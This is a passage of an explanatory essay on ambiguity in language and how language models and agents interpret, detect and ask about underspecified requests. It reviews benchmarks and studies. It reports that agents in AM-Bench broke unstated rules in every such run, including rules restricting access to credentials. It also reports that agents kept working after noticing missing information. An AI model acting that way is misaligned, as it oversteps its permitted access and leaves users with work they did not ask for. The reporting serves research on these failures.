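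Listeners normally hear the rest of the sentence too, which removes much of this uncertainty. But a sentence has many words, and even small chances of error add up. Many of these errors would be harmless, because dictionaries distinguish senses very finely. In his 2009 survey of word sense disambiguation, Roberto Navigli reports that human annotators agree on 67% to 80% of cases for fine-grained senses and about 90% for coarse ones. A word's measured ambiguity therefore depends on how finely the list divides its senses, just as a message's ambiguity depends on how finely the model divides intentions.

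In 2015, Samuel Bowman and colleagues collected five labels for each of about 57,000 pairs of sentences. Each label was one person's judgment of whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All five labels agreed for 58% of the pairs, and individual labels matched the majority label 89% of the time. In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found that such disagreements often persisted when they collected more judgments and varied how much context people saw, so carelessness cannot explain them all.

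These disagreements do not measure ε either, because two people can agree about what a speaker meant and still disagree about how certain a conclusion must be before it counts as implied. Agreement doesn't prove that a message is clear. If a hundred clerks hear "Boston, please" and each names the most probable intention, they will all agree and all be wrong about 40% of the travellers who say it.

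### Questions with missing details

Written questions often leave out details that affect the answer, such as the year in "Who was the president?" *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) randomly sampled 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection based on real search queries. AmbigQA's annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 more specific versions each.

A question's ambiguity depends on how common each reading is, not just on how many readings there are. If 97% of the people who ask a question mean the same thing, its ambiguity is 0.03, however many other readings it has. AmbigQA lists the readings but not how many people intended each one.

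Requests to AI assistants have similar gaps. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a report. In 176 of 203 cases (87%) where a researcher reworded a question after reading an answer, the final version added information, usually about the question's scope, its technical terms or the kind of answer the researcher preferred.

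The 87% figure covers only conversations in which someone reworded a question, so the share among all questions is probably lower. Some researchers may also have changed their minds after reading the first answer. In those cases the added information reflects a new intention, and the first question may have expressed the old one well.

### Jiang's evidence for a small ε

In *Natural Languages as ε-Ambiguity Languages*, Jiang uses several of these kinds of evidence to argue that ε is small, but gives no figures. Jiang says that a word's most frequent sense often accounts for a large majority of its uses. Raganato and colleagues' 65% is a majority, but the remaining 35% is not small. Jiang also argues that misunderstandings in conversation are infrequent and that people repair them efficiently. Dingemanse and colleagues' results support the claim about efficiency, but they don't show how common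 misunderstandings are, because they are given as repairs per minute and include trouble hearing.

Jiang also uses the sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell", which readers often misunderstand at first because they take "raced" as the main verb. The complete sentence has only one grammatical reading, in which the horse that someone raced past the barn fell. A reader who never finds it has failed to use the available evidence, so the example concerns the reader's limits more than the ambiguity of the message.

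Jiang also points out that language models give more varied replies to vague prompts, and treats this as a sign that ε is above zero. But replies can vary for other reasons. A request for a random joke is clear, yet a good listener should still tell different jokes. And a model tuned to give its most probable answer may reply to an ambiguous prompt the same way every time.

Ambiguity may well be low when friends talk face to face, since they share a context and can easily check what they heard. It is less clear that ambiguity is low in short written requests to strangers or machines, because these leave so much out. This evidence does not provide an estimate of ε for either kind of message.

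### Whether a model's replies follow the intention or the wording

Researchers can test the listener separately from the language by using messages with almost no ambiguity, so that a misreading is the listener's error. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, wrote questions asking for numerical estimates on subjects such as travel and personal finance. They changed one or more values in each question, such as the income in a question about tax, and counted each version as a different intention. They also reworded the questions by translating them through several languages and back into English. Five Llama and Gemma models answered each prompt up to 25 times, giving about 1.8 million answers.

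Kunievsky and Evans then divided the variance of the answers into parts due to the intention, the wording, and the differences between repeated answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model estimates driving times for two distances. Its average answers are 10 and 20 minutes, each wording shifts the average up or down by 2 minutes, and repeated answers to the same prompt have a variance of 21. The three parts are 25, 4 and 21, so the intention accounts for 50% of the variance, the wording for 8% and repetition for 42%.

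The intention accounted for about 20% of the variance in the two smallest models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and for about 50% in the three larger ones, with 12 to 70 billion. The larger models also reacted more to the wording. In the small models, most of the variance came from differences between repeated answers to the same prompt.

These percentages depend on how different the chosen intentions are. Doubling the gaps between the average answers would quadruple the first part of the variance, which could raise its share from 20% to 50% without any improvement in the model. All five models answered the same questions, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

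Not all the remaining variance comes from misreading. The questions ask for rough estimates, and someone who understands a question perfectly may still answer it differently the next time. Only the variation due to wording clearly counts against a model, and some of that could come from translations that slightly changed the meaning. The prompts also state the values that distinguish one intention from another, so the experiment shows whether models use information they are given, but not how well they infer an unstated purpose.

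### Intentions that a model encodes but does not act on

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studied both stated and unstated purposes. In each test message, someone shows the model something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Some messages state which, for instance by asking the model to be blunt about flaws. Others only hint at it. A birthday present for the person's mother suggests a wish for recognition, while a piece for a portfolio suggests a wish for criticism.

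Kwon trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's internal state, for each of six open models from four families. The probes identified the stated intentions perfectly, even in wordings left out of their training, and the unstated ones with an accuracy of 0.87 to 0.95. A classifier based only on which words occurred scored 0.48 on the stated intentions and 0.65 on the unstated ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

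The models did not always act on this information. When people expressed pride in their work and did not ask for criticism, three of the six models still offered feedback 35% to 43% of the time, and the other three 7% to 18% of the time. The gap between internal states and behaviour was weaker and less consistent for unstated intentions, so Kwon's evidence for it comes mainly from messages that made the person's wishes clear. These failures come from the models, because the messages contained the evidence and a probe could find it in the internal states.

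A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it as the probe does. To test this, Kwon pushed the models' internal states in the direction associated with a wish for recognition while they replied. In the three models with the gap, the share of replies without unwanted feedback rose from 57–65% to 85–98%. But in two of these models, the same change also reduced how often they gave feedback to people who had asked for it, from 77% to 7% in one and from 80% to 12% in the other. The change made these two models treat nearly everyone as wanting recognition, rather than making them better at telling who did.

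Plain instructions had mixed effects on the smallest Qwen model. It withheld unwanted feedback 65% of the time by default, 93% when the prompt stated what the person wanted, and 45% when a vaguer prompt told it to consider what the person was looking for.

The probe's accuracy of 0.95 for unstated intentions also shows only that it almost always agreed with labels Kwon chose, because no speakers with real intentions took part. Real speakers may be harder to read. For example, someone who puts a birdhouse in a portfolio may still want only applause, and no listener could learn this from the message.

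### Changing the order of the evidence

If the order of evidence carries no information, it should not affect an ideal listener's conclusions. In *Introducing RoséBench* (2026), Kucharski gave language models 100 statements containing "rose" and asked how many were about rosé wine. In the first list, 70 statements were about the flower and 30 about the wine. Some models overcounted the statements about wine, and others undercounted them.

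A second list had 10 clear statements about the flower, then 60 ambiguous ones about the flower, then 30 ambiguous ones about the wine. In this order, many models correctly answered about 30. When Kucharski reversed the order, their answers changed greatly, and when he shuffled the statements, the answers varied widely.

A model's total can be wrong because the statements themselves are ambiguous. "The rose color looked delicate rather than bold" could describe a flower or a wine, and only the writer knows which. But a listener who treats the statements as independent, given the overall share of wine, should reach the same total whatever order the statements come in.

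A listener might instead assume that neighbouring statements tend to have the same subject. Shuffling the statements would then remove useful evidence and could reasonably change the listener's answer. Reversing the list keeps the same statements next to each other, so it should make little difference even to this listener. The reversal result is therefore stronger evidence than the shuffling result that the models misused the information they had. One possible cause is that most language models process each statement using only the text before it, so clear statements at the end cannot affect how the model encodes earlier ambiguous ones.

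Some models also have difficulty counting to a hundred. Kucharski's results do not separate counting errors from interpretation errors. Repeating the test with 100 clear statements in different orders would show how much of the effect comes from counting.

### Whether models notice ambiguity

In 2023, Alisa Liu and colleagues published an early test called AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 sentence pairs with various kinds of ambiguity. When they asked GPT-4 to write out the possible readings, human judges accepted 32% of its attempts, compared with 90% of the readings in AmbiEnt.

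Su and Cardie later tested how ten models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, handle ambiguous questions. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked the questions, they almost always answered, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

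Su and Cardie's conclusion that models detect the ambiguity but don't show it is plausible, but the recognition figures overstate how well models detect it. Most models were noticeably worse at recognising unambiguous questions, because they tended to call too many questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would recognise 100% of the ambiguous ones without distinguishing them from the rest. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, classifying about 90% of the unambiguous questions correctly but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones.

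A model may also lack the knowledge needed to recognize that a question is ambiguous. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. They call the number of valid answers "world ambiguity" and the number that a particular model can produce "model ambiguity". If a model has information about only one of the films, the question appears to have a single answer.

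To find which answers are available to a model, Tang and colleagues ask it several times to list all plausible answers to a question. For each candidate, the model writes a more specific question that should lead to that answer, then answers the new question several times. They keep the candidate only if the model reliably gives that answer. Larger models generally had more of the valid answers available, but even the best model had far fewer than the questions have.

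This separates missing knowledge from a failure to use knowledge, but it draws the line in a slightly odd place. A model might know that there are two films but not who voiced the snake in one of them. Tang and colleagues would count only one available answer, even though the model knows enough to ask which film the person means. Both of their measures also count answers without weighting them by how often people want each one, so neither measures ε.

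### How often models ask

Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on VagueBench, which they built by removing information from complete requests. One complete request is "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications". The first vague version removes the word "summarize" but keeps the other details, and the second is "Help me work on this article". The table shows how often models asked a question before answering.

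| Model | Purpose unclear | Purpose and details unclear | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | not given |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | not given |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained to ask | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The first kind of vague request may not need a clarifying question. Someone who asks for five bullet points about an article's economic implications probably wants a summary, so a listener can reasonably guess, but VagueBench still counts a direct answer as a mistake. "Help me work on this article" leaves much more open, so the low rates are harder to defend for that kind of request.

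Prompting made the model ask more questions without making it better at judging when a question was necessary. The prompted model asked about complete requests slightly more often than about requests with an unclear purpose (last column). This casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' view that the effect of prompting is evidence that the ability to ask was already present but suppressed.

Training did teach the model this distinction. Zhang and colleagues built a map of possible conversations for each training request and rewarded questions that uncovered missing information or led to better answers later. They also scored how well the final answers covered the user's original needs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training raised this score from 0.49 to 0.64 when only the purpose was unclear. It also raised the score from 0.58 to 0.74 for complete requests, about which the model rarely asked anything,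 so much of the improvement may have come from better answers in general. When the details were missing as well, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.67, a gain large enough to suggest that the questions helped.

The users in these tests were simulated and revealed a missing detail whenever the model asked about it, which real users might not do.

Another trained system, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6% of the underspecified instructions in a different collection. It decided correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, including those that needed no question. Models can evidently learn to ask more selectively, though widely used ones rarely ask by default.

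### What happens when an agent does not ask

A wrong guess can do more damage when an agent is carrying out a task than when a model is only answering a question. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks, each in a complete version and six versions with something unclear or missing. It combined five models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 variants, with four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task and obeyed all the task's rules, including any removed from the instructions.

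With complete instructions, 76.5% of runs succeeded. Nobody answered the agents' questions during the tests, so Huang and colleagues estimated how the agents would have done with answers. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the same system's average under complete instructions.

| What the instructions lacked | Successful runs | Estimate if the agents' questions had received full answers |
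|---|---|---|
| A clear goal | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Any stated goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Clear context | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Key context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Clear rules | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Any mention of the relevant rules | 0.0% | 3.2% |

On the same assumptions, agents that asked in every run would have reached 76.5% success in every row. When the goal was missing, answers to the questions that agents did ask would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6%, which leaves an estimated loss of about 40 percentage points from not asking. Even skilled interpretation could not reliably recover a goal missing from the instructions, but the agents could have asked for it.

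The last row shows how hard it is to notice a missing rule. Agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, but broke an unstated rule every time. A listener cannot deduce an arbitrary rule that nobody mentions, but some of these rules restricted access to credentials or other protected information. A cautious agent might have guessed that this information was off limits or asked for permission.

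How often agents asked questions also depended on the harness, the software surrounding the model. The same five models asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions when they used a harness called NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three harnesses. A low rate of questions can therefore partly reflect the harness, as well as the model's failure to see the ambiguity.

Deep research agents can also fail less visibly, by writing an accurate, well-sourced report that answers the wrong question. Wen and colleagues removed or obscured details in questions from three existing tests and gave the altered questions to three agents, one of which used GPT-5.4. The reports met the needs behind the original questions less well, although their sources supported their claims about as often as before.

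The agents' search terms also drew less on the user's question and more on what the models had learned in training. An ideal listener would similarly rely more on prior knowledge when the message contains less evidence. The agents' mistake was to continue on that basis when they could have asked the user for clarification. According to Wen and colleagues, they often continued without asking even after recognising that something was missing.

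### Terms that nobody has settled

Sometimes even the writer has not decided what a term in a message means. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes what happens when a language model picks one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. Its examples include "hate speech" in a platform's rules and "qualified" in a search for job candidates. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books that a new law prohibited because they depicted "sex acts".

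They use "ambiguity" for two problems. The first is a word with several meanings that a listener has to choose between, such as "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. The second is a word with one meaning but no exact boundary, such as "tall". They don't count words such as "bat" as ambiguous when the context makes one sense clearly correct, since choosing that sense is ordinary interpretation.

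These cases do not fit Jiang's assumption that every message expresses a single, definite intention. If lawmakers agreed on a phrase without agreeing on where it stops applying, there is no hidden θ to recover in a borderline case, and a model cannot be blamed for failing to find one. It can still mislead people if it presents its own choice as the established meaning instead of naming the alternatives or stating which one it used.

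People also settle the meaning of disputed terms, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose one reading to be useful. They worry about models because one system can apply the same reading to a very large number of cases, users tend to treat its output as final, and it usually lacks the procedures people can use to challenge a court or an official. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often this happens. To see why scale matters, suppose 60% of officials would read a term one way and 40% another. If 1,000 officials each decide one case, both readings stay in use, and people can compare the results. A model that always picks the more common reading applies it in all 1,000 cases, and people cannot tell from the decisions that another reading was possible.
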